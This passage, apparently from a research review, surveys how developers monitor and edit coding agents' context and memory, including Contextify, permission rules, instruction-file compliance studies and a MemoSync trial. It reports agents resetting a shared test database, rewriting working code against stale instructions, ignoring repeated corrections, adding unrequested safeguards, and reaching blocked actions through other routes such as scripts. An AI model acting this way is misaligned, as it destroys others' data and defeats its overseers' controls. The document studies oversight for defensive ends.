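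A dollar is trivial compared with another team's data, so cost is no reason to leave a dangerous note in place, though it is a reason to avoid constantly tidying the context. Ten early edits made together cost about as much as one, because the cost depends only on the position of the earliest edit. Ten edits with a model call after each cost about ten times as much. Removing a 10,000-token file at token 20,000 costs about 88 cents extra and then saves a fifth of a cent per step, so it would take 440 further steps to recover the cost. The reason to remove text is therefore to improve the agent's decisions, not to save money.

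These prices favour the edits that products already offer. Appending a 50-token warning costs a twentieth of a cent, and a rollback is also cheap because the shortened conversation matches text already in the cache. An edit adds nothing to the bill if the developer returns after the cache has expired, since the provider has to reprocess the whole context anyway.

perceptiontheory's experiment with Pi gives an idea of what continual editing can cost. After each turn, GPT-5.4 read the context of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and could rewrite it. On a small but cluttered repair task, it did so 12 times. The run took 567 seconds and cost $1.06, while the smaller model working alone took 43 seconds and cost $0.015. The code passed its tests both times. Much of the extra cost presumably came from running the larger model, and this was one informal comparison, but it shows that an editor with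 full control over the context can intervene far more than the task requires.

### Contextify and mixed-initiative context

Li and colleagues built Contextify to give users the edits that ordinary chat lacks. They use it to explore what they call mixed-initiative context, in which either the user or the machine may propose changes to how the context is organised.

The smallest piece of context is a unit, which is one message from the user or the AI. The user can edit a unit, delete it or make it inactive. An inactive unit stays on the screen, but the model doesn't receive it. Units form structures, which consist of a main line of conversation and its branches. A map beside the chat shows these as connected nodes. The user can also extract a pattern, such as a reusable procedure, from several selected units and apply it in later conversations.

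By default, the model receives all active units from the beginning to the current point when the user is on the main line. On a branch, it receives the main line up to where the branch began, plus the branch itself, but nothing from parallel branches. If the user resumes from the middle of a conversation, the system leaves out what came later. The user can override any of these defaults by including or excluding particular units. When the user deletes a unit that connects others, Contextify puts an empty placeholder in its position to preserve the structure.

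The AI can suggest opening a branch when the topic shifts, returning to the main line when a side question is settled, or extracting a pattern. These suggestions take effect only if the user approves them. The AI doesn't propose changes to the wording of individual units, so it wouldn't offer to correct the database note.

The display is not quite complete. When the user moves between the main line and branches, Contextify compresses information from both, and Li and colleagues deliberately kept this step out of the interface. An excluded message might therefore survive in a summary that the user can't see, much as the agent's plan can survive compaction in Claude Code.

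Li and colleagues tested the prototype with six people who regularly used ChatGPT or similar systems. Each participant spent 15 minutes designing a hardware product with ChatGPT and 15 minutes designing another with Contextify, after about three minutes of practice. One product was meant to help people stay focused, and the other to help them keep track of everyday objects. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks, recorded the sessions and interviewed everyone afterwards.

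Participants gave Contextify an average of 72.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable for a deliberately bare interface. They did not report a score for ChatGPT, so the two can't be compared on this measure. Participants estimated that a newcomer would need 20 minutes to two hours to learn the system.

The most relevant finding for oversight is that participants' sense of control came mainly from seeing the context. One said, "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not." However, the evidence consists of interview remarks, and every participant who could see the context could also edit it. A version that showed the map but allowed no edits would have separated the effect of seeing the context from that of editing it. One participant also attributed their sense of control to the simplicity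 of working with whole projects instead of individual messages.

Participants differed in how much of the context they wanted to organise themselves. Three of the six preferred to leave this to the AI, and one of these three wanted to review only the high-level structure. Another participant liked branching but said they forgot about it unless prompted. For short tasks, managing the context took more effort than it saved, and one participant opened a new chat instead.

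The study did not test coding, because Contextify handles only natural-language conversation, with no files, commands or test databases. It also did not test whether participants could find errors, such as a false statement planted in the context. A participant could have felt fully in control while an outdated note remained among the active units.

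## Whether an edit changes what the agent does

Suppose the developer finds the stale note in time and changes it in the agent's context to "Another team uses the test database. Do not reset it." The agent will probably leave the database alone, but it could still reset it.

### Influence and enforcement

A language model uses the working context to assign a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one, usually with some randomness. A tool call is a sequence of tokens chosen this way. Correcting the note might cut the probability of a reset command from 70% to 1%, but other items in the context, such as the failing tests or an earlier plan to reset the database, still raise it.

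A permission rule works differently, because the harness checks each tool call against the rules before running it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first matching rule applies. If the developer adds a deny rule for the project's reset command, Claude Code won't run that command even if everything in the context favors running it.

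However, a deny rule covers only the calls that match it, so the agent could still delete the same records with a short Python script. The University of Vermont similarly warns in its guide to Claude Code that built-in file tools and shell commands reach the same files by different paths, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. A database account that can't delete the other team's records would stop the script as well.

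The stale note stays in the context, as it does after the developer refuses an approval prompt, and may lead the agent to try another route. The developer therefore has good reason to correct the note as well.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a one-page rules file alongside a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. With the gate in place, agents attempted five forbidden requests in 90 steps, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made such requests less likely.

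The file did change how one agent, Codex, wrote code. It recommended a safeguard against repeated requests, though the tasks did not require one. Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. With a neutral file of the same length, Codex scored 100%, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The other three agents kept to the tasks, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

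*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to convert instruction files into executable checks. If the agent tries to run a forbidden command, the harness blocks it and returns a message that names the rule. On 300 programming tasks, compliance with the rules was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the text alone. Part of the remaining non-compliance may come from rules that require judgement about code design, for which the system only issues warnings.

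### Testing the effect of one item

Running the agent repeatedly with and without the stale note can show how much the note affects the agent's actions. The model, harness and project files have to stay the same across runs, and each run needs its own disposable copy of the database.

Suppose the agent resets the database in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it. The rates are 0.70 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.55. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

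$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.25,$$

or 0.30 to 0.80. The note clearly makes a reset more likely, although 20 runs of each kind don't show precisely by how much.

The agent still reset the database three times without the note. Deleting the note removes the permission, but resetting the database is still the easiest way to make the tests pass. Another 20 runs with the corrected note would show whether a warning works better than a deletion. Even if the agent never reset the database in those runs, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The test can show that an edit has an effect, but it would take far more runs to show that the edit makes the agent safe.

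A single rerun is much weaker evidence. If the developer deletes the note, runs the task once and sees no reset, the deletion may have worked, but the agent would also have left the database alone in 30% of runs with the note in place. One run of each kind would show a reset with the note and none without it only about 60% of the time (0.70 × 0.85). Both runs would turn out the same 36% of the time. In the remaining 4.5%, the agent would reset the database only in the run without the note, so the note would appear to protect it.

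Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) repeated an experiment at that setting with identical inputs, and six of 70 tasks, about 9%, switched between solved and unsolved.

The measured effect also depends on where the runs start. Runs from the beginning of the session show the note's full effect, including any plan the agent bases on it. A developer who finds the note after the agent has written the plan needs to start all runs from that moment, with the plan still in the context. Removing the note could then have a much smaller effect, because the plan repeats what the note said.

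### What the agent needs to edit code

The same method can show which larger parts of the context matter. Sam-Bodden's main experiment used 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each solution. Each task required changing more than one file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received those files in one of three forms.

| What the model received | Average tokens | Tasks solved |
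| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to edit, with an outline of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| The code to edit, without the rest | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outline would help, but it didn't. The two shortened versions differed by two tasks, which is well within the variation between identical reruns. Both did at least as well as whole files while using about a third of the tokens or fewer. But they also showed the model where to make its changes, so the result doesn't prove that the surrounding code was harmful.

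A user who knew which code the agent needed could therefore probably remove much of the surrounding code without making the edit worse. Sam-Bodden knew this from the reference solutions, which a user supervising live work does not have. The model also had to answer without running tests or opening further files, whereas a normal agent could recover some missing code by reading it again.

In a separate test, the model answered 27 of 45 questions about how pieces of code behave when it had the source, but only 4 when it had a summary of up to 180 tokens. A summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no more useful than one by a model with 3 billion parameters. Deleting unrelated code is a safer way to save space than summarising code the agent is about to edit.

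### Instruction files change the work more than the result

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with instruction files, using four agents and 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 2 points on the same tasks, which could also be chance.

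With an instruction file, the agents nevertheless ran more tests, read more files and used more of the project's own tools. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it, so the file may not account for the whole difference.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri found that in near misses, the agents had usually made a design or implementation mistake that the file could not have prevented. Because the sample was small, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

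In one of Khatri's three projects, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. The comparison covered only a few tasks, but a supervisor might want this kind of change. Both studies judged success by whether the finished code passed tests, so an agent could score perfectly even if it reset a shared database. The lack of improvement in test results is therefore no reason to think that a corrected note would have no effect.

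### How often agents follow written rules

In real projects, agents follow some instructions consistently and others not at all. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for instructions in these files and applied them to changes agents made. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% every time and never followed 37.3%. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

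These figures are rough. Half of the instructions applied to no more than three changes, and 26.3% applied to just one, so each of those could only score 0% or 100%. In a sample the researchers inspected, only 71.3% of the checks tested the instruction correctly. The researchers also didn't compare the results with agents that lacked the instructions, so an agent could get credit for something it would have done anyway.

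The method's checks can examine the code an agent saved but not the commands it ran, so they leave out many of the rules that matter most for oversight. "Run the linter" fell outside the study for this reason, and "Do not reset the test database" probably would too.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, avoided giving instructions undeserved credit by testing an arbitrary rule that no agent would plausibly follow unprompted. Agents had to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function they added or changed. The researchers added the rule, in four wordings, to the instruction files for 86 tasks and ran each version three times. The table shows how often an agent marked every such function.

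| Model | Direct instruction | With a reason | "If you change a function..." | "Never change a function without..." |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in another harness, so the harness may explain part of the large gap between the pairs. Comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 is more informative because they shared a harness. The stronger of the two was much less sensitive to wording.

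The rule in the last column used a double negative to require an extra action, whereas obeying a ban on resetting a database means not taking an action. The result therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore prohibitions. The researchers also tried only one sentence for each style. A developer who wants to protect the database should still state the rule directly rather than as a condition, since the conditional version did worse than the direct one with all four models.

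Other features of the file seem to matter less. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) varied the file's size, the instruction's position, the number of files and whether there was a contradictory instruction. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, none of these changed how often agents complied.

### When added text works and when it fails

The closest experimental parallel to the stale database note comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small projects whose instruction files described an outdated convention. A file might specify `print`, while all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

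The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex rarely mentioned it. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's instruction file. The added sentence instructed the agent to follow the existing code when the code and the documentation conflicted, and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). Codex stopped rewriting old code, and every run passed its tests. This is strong evidence that a small edit can redirect a recent agent.

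The sentence wouldn't protect the test database, because nothing in the project's code contradicts the note. The danger of leaving the note alone still applies, since an agent may act on an outdated line even when it sees evidence against it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* reached a very different result. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents tasks in projects with rules about AI-generated contributions. Some rules required the agent to add a step, such as disclosing AI use, while others required it to refuse the task or hand it off. No agent refused or handed off a task in the basic runs.

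This is partly because the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so the rule was usually missing from the context. When the researchers quoted the rules in the prompt, disclosure rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. But when they quoted the ban on AI contributions, refusals stayed at 0% for three agents, and GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs. With 30 runs per condition, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%.

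Xu and Wu's sentence settled a choice that the agent had to make anyway, and following it helped complete the task. Yang and colleagues' ban required the agent to abandon the task the user had just assigned. The models also differed (GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 are newer), but the gap between disclosure and refusal appeared within the same models. The database warning falls somewhere between these cases because it rules out the easiest solution but still lets the agent fix the tests another way.

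### Interventions by AI supervisors

These experiments put the text in place before the agent started. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested interventions during a run. Its agents handled simulated office work for an online retailer, such as refunds, cancellations and stock corrections. The supervisors were other AI models, not people.

Before each irreversible action, the supervisor received a record of the run so far and could either let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once and didn't know whether the run would eventually fail. The researchers then restored the simulated office to its state just before the replaced action and let the original agent continue from there, five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

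Comparison with the original action is essential because a useless intervention could otherwise seem to rescue more than a quarter of the runs. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of the new attempts.

Five models supervised 87 runs, 62 of which had originally failed. On the failed runs, their interventions raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. On the 25 runs that had originally succeeded, the supervisors intervened one to eight times, with almost no effect on the outcome.

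When GPT-6.1 Sol could read a whole failed run and knew that the run had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points during live supervision. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order, and many came early. Such an intervention resembles a context edit because it supplies information but leaves the later decision to the agent. Canale and Soulis suggest that the agent could then repeat its mistake.

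Supplying information can still work well at the right moment. In the hindsight test of 13 models, corrections improved success by an average of 41.1 points when they made the agent read something it had skipped, and by 46.5 when they redid the faulty action. The two groups involved different failures, so the small gap is weak evidence of which approach is better.

Many failing runs in the experiment contain a moment when one change can still rescue them, but the experiment doesn't show that a person would recognise that moment. Runs had an average of 17 points at which the supervisor had to decide, and the two most successful supervisors averaged 5,906 and 8,660 tokens, mostly reasoning, at each one. Few developers would study every action that closely. But a person may know something that isn't in the record, such as another team's use of a database. The retail tasks also differ from coding,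 and all of the failed runs came from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to repair.

### Corrections in real sessions

Some reports that coding agents fail to respond to users' corrections come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38.3% of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint.

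Only 9.33% of the episodes ended with a visible resolution. The researchers classify the other 90.67% as unknown rather than as corrections that agents ignored. Developers often move on without saying that a problem has gone away, but they are likely to complain again if it persists. The study therefore can't show how often corrections work.

It does show that agents seldom caught these mistakes themselves. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99%. Some agents also kept breaking a constraint after repeated objections, which fits developers' reports that redirection can fail.

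In most of these cases, the instruction was probably still in the context. The researchers attributed 36.5% of episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3% to the loss of earlier context. A language model assigned these labels and matched human experts on the cause 72% of the time, but the gap is large enough to remain even if many labels are wrong. The sessions mostly predate the current models, and the rate of such episodes per user message fell over the period.

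Conditions were harder for a correction in one of these sessions than for Xu and Wu's sentence. Their sentence was in the context from the beginning, before the agent had formed a plan, and it addressed a conflict the researchers had anticipated. A developer objects after the agent has acted on a different understanding, and the messages that express this understanding usually remain in the context. Tang and colleagues also counted only episodes in which something had gone wrong, so their figures leave out instructions that worked the first time.

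For the test database, this is a reason to correct the note before the session starts, or at least before the agent writes a plan. If the plan already exists, the correction should explicitly reject it, for example, "Drop your plan to reset the database. Another team uses it. Change the tests instead." The developer should also add the deny rule, which works the same way however late the correction comes.

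## A controlled trial of shared control over agent memory

The developer has to look at the database note in time to correct it before the agent plans a reset. MemoSync, a research system for coding agents, gives the developer a chance to do this in every turn. The agent proposes what to remember and which notes to use, and the developer approves or changes the proposals before work begins. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and reports a test with 132 people, compared with six in the study of Contextify.

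### How developers manage memory now

Zhang and colleagues began by interviewing 12 developers, half of them students, who regularly used coding agents on several projects. Each brought the conversation logs and instruction files from a recent project and went through them with a researcher.

None of the 12 developers maintained their agent's memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only when a result was wrong. A developer with this habit would miss the database note, because the tests pass after the reset. One developer opened Codex's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had asked an agent what it remembered, but the answer is only the agent's own report.

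All 12 wanted to see and edit the memory the agent was using, and to stop the agent if it acted on the wrong note. They also wanted the agent to ask before writing anything to memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) gives a good reason for the last request. It examined how two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that users never acknowledged. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. If a coding agent did the same, its own suggestion that a database was disposable could become a note that looks like the team's decision.

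### One turn with MemoSync

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the system with a fictional developer, Ben, who asks the agent to add the payment service Stripe to an online shop that already accepts PayPal.

Before the agent starts, MemoSync proposes new notes based on the conversation, such as "All amounts in this project settle in USD". Ben decides whether each note should apply to all his work, to this project or only to this session. MemoSync also finds a useful lesson in another of Ben's projects and rewrites it for the shop. It then points out existing notes that conflict, overlap or seem out of date. Ben keeps a note that prices are whole numbers of cents and retires one that calls for decimal dollars. Nothing changes in the stored memory without his approval.

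MemoSync next lists the notes it would add to the working context, with a sentence on how the agent would use each one. Ben can remove notes, add others from the store or ask for changes in plain language. He settles on six and clicks the start button.

The agent cites a note whenever it acts on one, and Ben can hover over the citation to read the note. He sees the agent take an order total from the customer's request while citing a rule that says to recompute totals from stored prices. He stops the agent, types a correction and lets it continue.

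When the turn ends, an audit reports whether each note was violated, shaped the work, had no visible effect, or did not apply. The audit runs in a separate branch of the conversation and covers the whole exchange, so it can find violations the agent never mentioned. In Ben's next turn, the agent enters a charge of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250 cents. The audit catches this, and Ben makes the rule mandatory for the following turn.

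In the test database example, the most useful step would be showing a short list of notes before the agent starts, which ordinary displays don't do. If the stale note appeared among six items, with an expected use such as "Reset the database if tests find unexpected records", a developer who knew about the other team could remove it in seconds.

The automatic checks would help less. The check for outdated notes would probably miss the stale one, because nothing contradicts it. The audit compares the agent's actions with its notes, not with the facts. If the agent followed the stale note and reset the database, the audit would show that the note had influenced the work, but only after the data was gone.

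The agent's selection can also hide a problem. If a second note recorded that another team relied on the database and the agent left it off the list, the developer would have to notice that it was missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's choices influence what developers see, and recommend showing which notes the agent left out and why.

### The trial

Zhang and colleagues recruited 136 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. All had used at least one AI coding assistant. The researchers excluded four who failed attention checks or did not finish properly, and the remaining 132 formed three groups of 44. The groups had similar experience with agents and agent memory.

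Everyone used the same agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, but each group had a different form of memory:

- **MemoSync:** Participants reviewed and controlled memory as Ben does.
- **Automatic memory:** The agent updated its own memory, which held up to 50 entries. Participants could read a summary and ask for changes, but couldn't edit entries directly.
- **Markdown file:** Participants and the agent could both edit a shared text file, and the harness put the whole file into the context at the start of every turn.

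Each participant built two websites, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, with two sessions per website. The second session extended the code from the first. Participants read a short brief and had to describe the task to the agent in their own words, because the server rejected prompts that nearly copied the brief.

The tasks came from a benchmark introduced in *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Its 30 test items for these two websites check, for example, whether a search finds matching apartments, whether a booking reaches the database and whether the page has a linen background. An AI evaluator operates each website and scores the items. Lu and colleagues had people review 600 judgments by the benchmark's original evaluators, and the reviewers agreed with 90.5% to 97.5% of them, depending on the type of test. Zhang and colleagues used a newer evaluator, GPT-5.6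 Sol, so its error rate may differ.

### Alignment, monitoring and control

After each session, participants saw every item in the agent's memory and answered questions about it. The researchers used the answers to calculate two of their three main measures:

- **Memory alignment** is the agreement between what the agent stored and what the participant wanted it to store.
- **Monitoring accuracy** is how accurately the participant judged what the agent remembered.
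- **Control accuracy** is how far the finished code reflected the memory the participant wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol judged this from the code.

Each measure has a score for content, meaning what a note says, and one for scope, meaning where it applies. For a rating $q$ from 1 to 5, the content score is

$$\frac{q - 1}{4},$$

so a rating of 5 counts as 100% and a rating of 4 as 75%.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Markdown file |
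| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Memory alignment, content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy, content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Monitoring actions over four sessions | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions over four sessions | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Tokens processed, in millions | 16.9 | 24.0 | 20.9 |

### Better websites from the first session

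The MemoSync group earned about 18 of the 30 points, compared with 14 for automatic memory and 15 for the Markdown file. Both differences are statistically significant. A randomly chosen MemoSync participant would outscore a randomly chosen participant from the automatic memory group about 84% of the time, and one from the Markdown file group about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

The other two groups were a weak comparison for MemoSync. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent ten times per session without a person or any stored memory, and it scored about 50%. Participants with the Markdown file scored about the same, and those with automatic memory scored slightly lower. Only the MemoSync group scored clearly higher than the agent alone. The researchers did not test this comparison statistically, and the agent working alone may have received the brief in its original wording.

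MemoSync already led in the first session, before there were any notes from earlier sessions to carry over, so long-term memory can't explain that early lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MemoSync captured relevant notes from the first turn and selected the right ones for each later turn. The review may also have prompted participants to state their requirements more fully, or the audits may have led them to fix mistakes.

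The trial can't separate these explanations because MemoSync participants received all the features together. A version with only the list of notes, or only the audit, might have done nearly as well. Extra computation is an unlikely explanation, since the MemoSync group used about 30% fewer tokens than the automatic group, even counting the calls for reviews and audits.

Memory might still have helped later. Between the last two sessions, the MemoSync group's score relative to the average for the same task rose by 3.8 percentage points, while the automatic group's fell by 9.3, a significant difference. The Markdown group's score fell by 5.9 points, but its difference from the MemoSync group's could be due to chance.

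### Mixed results for scope

MemoSync had significantly better memory alignment on content than either the Markdown file or automatic memory. For both scope alone and content and scope combined, it beat the Markdown file, but its advantage over automatic memory was not significant. The same was true of monitoring accuracy.

In the first session after developers switched projects, scope alignment was 68.0% with MemoSync and 69.7% with automatic memory. Scope labels should matter most at this point, since a rule from the old project may not suit the new one. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the two websites used the same technology and had similar features, so most old notes probably still applied. Projects with conflicting rules would be a much better test of the labels.

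Control accuracy was significantly higher with MemoSync, but it was at least 89.9% in every group. The finished code usually reflected what participants wanted remembered, so there was little room for improvement.

### Many more actions, similar workload

Participants with MemoSync performed about 96 monitoring and control actions over the four sessions, or 24 per session, while the other groups performed fewer than ten in total. The interface partly explains this difference. MemoSync prompts users for approval, and each approval counts as a control action, while participants with automatic memory had no entries they could edit directly. The counts show that people completed the reviews, but they don't measure how carefully people read.

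After each session, participants rated the workload of monitoring and of control on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The groups did not differ significantly in monitoring workload, control workload, usability or active task time.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here half a standard deviation. For both kinds of workload, the tests ruled out a difference that large between MemoSync and either alternative, though the weakest result only just passed (p = .047, against a threshold of .05). A smaller increase in workload remains possible, which could matter more over a full working day than in a two-hour study.

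An earlier experiment had similar results. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to fit new information into lists of 30 notes, using either ChatGPT's document editor or a tool that highlighted conflicts. With the tool, participants made more edits (5.83 instead of 3.5 per task) and took longer (an average of 5 minutes 41 seconds instead of 4 minutes 7 seconds), but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. With only 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

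### Does better monitoring explain better alignment?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that monitoring is the main bottleneck: developers struggle to keep memory in line with their wishes because they don't know what it contains. Their support for this comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the estimate is

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

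where $a$ is MemoSync's effect on monitoring accuracy and $b$ is the relationship between monitoring accuracy and memory alignment among participants with the same kind of memory and the same control accuracy.

The analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, covers the 123 participants with complete data. In the comparison with the Markdown file, an estimated 20.2 percentage points of the improvement in alignment came through monitoring accuracy (95% interval 9.2 to 30.6). In the comparison with automatic memory, the estimate is 11.0 points, and the interval barely excludes zero (0.01 to 21.5). Neither the effect through control accuracy nor the effect that remained after accounting for both kinds of accuracy was significant.

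The weakness is in how the researchers measured alignment and monitoring accuracy. For alignment, participants rated how well each stored item matched what they wanted. For monitoring accuracy, they rated how completely and accurately they believed the agent remembered that item. Every item on the questionnaire was fully stored, so the correct answer to the monitoring question was always 5.

A participant who rated everything 5 would therefore score 100% on content for both measures, whatever they knew, and one who rated everything 4 would score 75% on both. These rating habits alone make the two measures correlate, which inflates $b$. The scope scores overlap too, because both compare the participant's answer with the scope the agent stored. Someone who names the same scope for what they want and what they believe the agent has will get both right or both wrong.

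Zhang and colleagues argue that if MemoSync's advantage had come only from better automatic proposals, some of it would have remained after they adjusted for monitoring and control accuracy. But if alignment and monitoring accuracy partly measure the same thing, adjusting for one will remove much of MemoSync's effect on the other, whatever caused that effect.

Participants may also have rated everything higher because they liked MemoSync, though usability ratings were similar across the groups, which counts against this. But people who have just approved a note will tend to say that it matches their wishes and that the agent remembers it. Approval would then raise both scores without either causing the other.

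Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well participants monitored the memory. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* warns that unmeasured causes of both the intermediate variable and the outcome can bias a mediation analysis even in a randomised experiment, and recommends sensitivity analyses to show how strong such causes would have to be to change the result. It also advises against requiring a significant overall effect, so the non-significant difference in combined alignment between MemoSync and automatic memory is not in itself an objection.

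*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* also lists timing and measurement error as difficulties. Participants in the MemoSync trial answered both sets of questions at the end of each session, so the data can't show that knowledge of the memory came before better alignment. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Cognitive Remediation on Recovery*, a study of a psychosis treatment, measured each variable in a different way, which made shared measurement errors less likely. Researchers observed the treatment, tested patients' cognition and asked patients about their goals.

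Zhang and colleagues have one measure that comes closer to this. They compared participants' ratings of how far each item had been applied with GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment. The average gap was 0.19 points on the five-point scale with MemoSync, compared with 0.42 for automatic memory and 0.38 for the Markdown file. This supports the idea that citations and audits help people see what memory does. But a habit of giving high ratings would also narrow the gap, since the code did reflect most of the items.

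### No dangerous notes to find

The researchers planted no false or harmful notes. The only artificial item was an attention check in the questionnaire, which looked like a memory item but told participants which answer to give. It could show that someone was reading the questionnaire, but not that they would notice a plausible false note while working.

The alignment scores also cover only what the agent had stored. If the agent never stored a warning that another team used a database, the missing warning would not lower the score. The task scores did not penalize harm either, because the 30 test items concern features of the two websites. The trial is therefore good evidence that MemoSync helped people build websites with an agent, but weak evidence about whether they would catch a dangerous instruction.

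The result is also limited by the model used in the trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller of two described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At the trial's effort setting, it scored 56.6% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 63.3% for the larger model at the same setting and 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. DeepSeek has since released a successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the best current agents are much more capable. A better agent might complete these small websites with little help, leaving MemoSync less to improve, though longer and more complicated projects may involve more memory to manage.

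The median participant spent 131 minutes on the study, including the tutorial and questionnaires. That is long enough for participants to learn a new interface, but too short to test whether they would keep reading its proposals after months of use.

### A week with nine developers

Zhang and colleagues then gave MemoSync to nine developers (five students and four engineers) for a week of work on their own projects. The researchers asked them to use it for at least two hours, recorded their actions and interviewed them at the end.

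Several developers fitted the reviews into their normal work. One had a Markdown memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full, and found the file easier to manage when proposals came up during the work. Others looked at the selected notes before a turn, or marked a note as mandatory when the agent had ignored it.

In two incidents, the system helped a developer catch a problem. One developer stopped the agent immediately after seeing it cite an incorrect note, which would have been hard to spot in the long logs of their previous tools. This is the study's closest match to the database example, because the developer recognised a bad note while the agent was acting on it. Another developer left the agent working while they wrote a paper, and returned to find that the audit had flagged a note the agent had not followed. They said they would have missed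 this in their old workflow.

The developers also wanted fewer interruptions. Two asked that the system carry out simple instructions without having them confirm the selected notes. Another felt that a clearly stated preference for a naming style should go straight into memory. The developer whose audit had caught the missed note wanted the system to fix such errors itself instead of waiting for approval.

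These requests are reasonable for naming styles, but less reasonable when a mistake is hard to undo. The agent could easily classify "The test database may be reset at any time" as a simple, explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues admit that MemoSync is poor at judging how serious a memory change is, so it asks for confirmation more often than necessary.

### Earned trust or reduced vigilance

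For six of the nine developers, agent execution made up a larger share of recorded activity in the second half than in the first, with longer stretches before the developer inspected or changed anything. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a greater willingness to delegate, and the interviews partly support them. One developer felt that the agent had become better at following their requirements and "gradually felt confident enough to delegate complex tasks".

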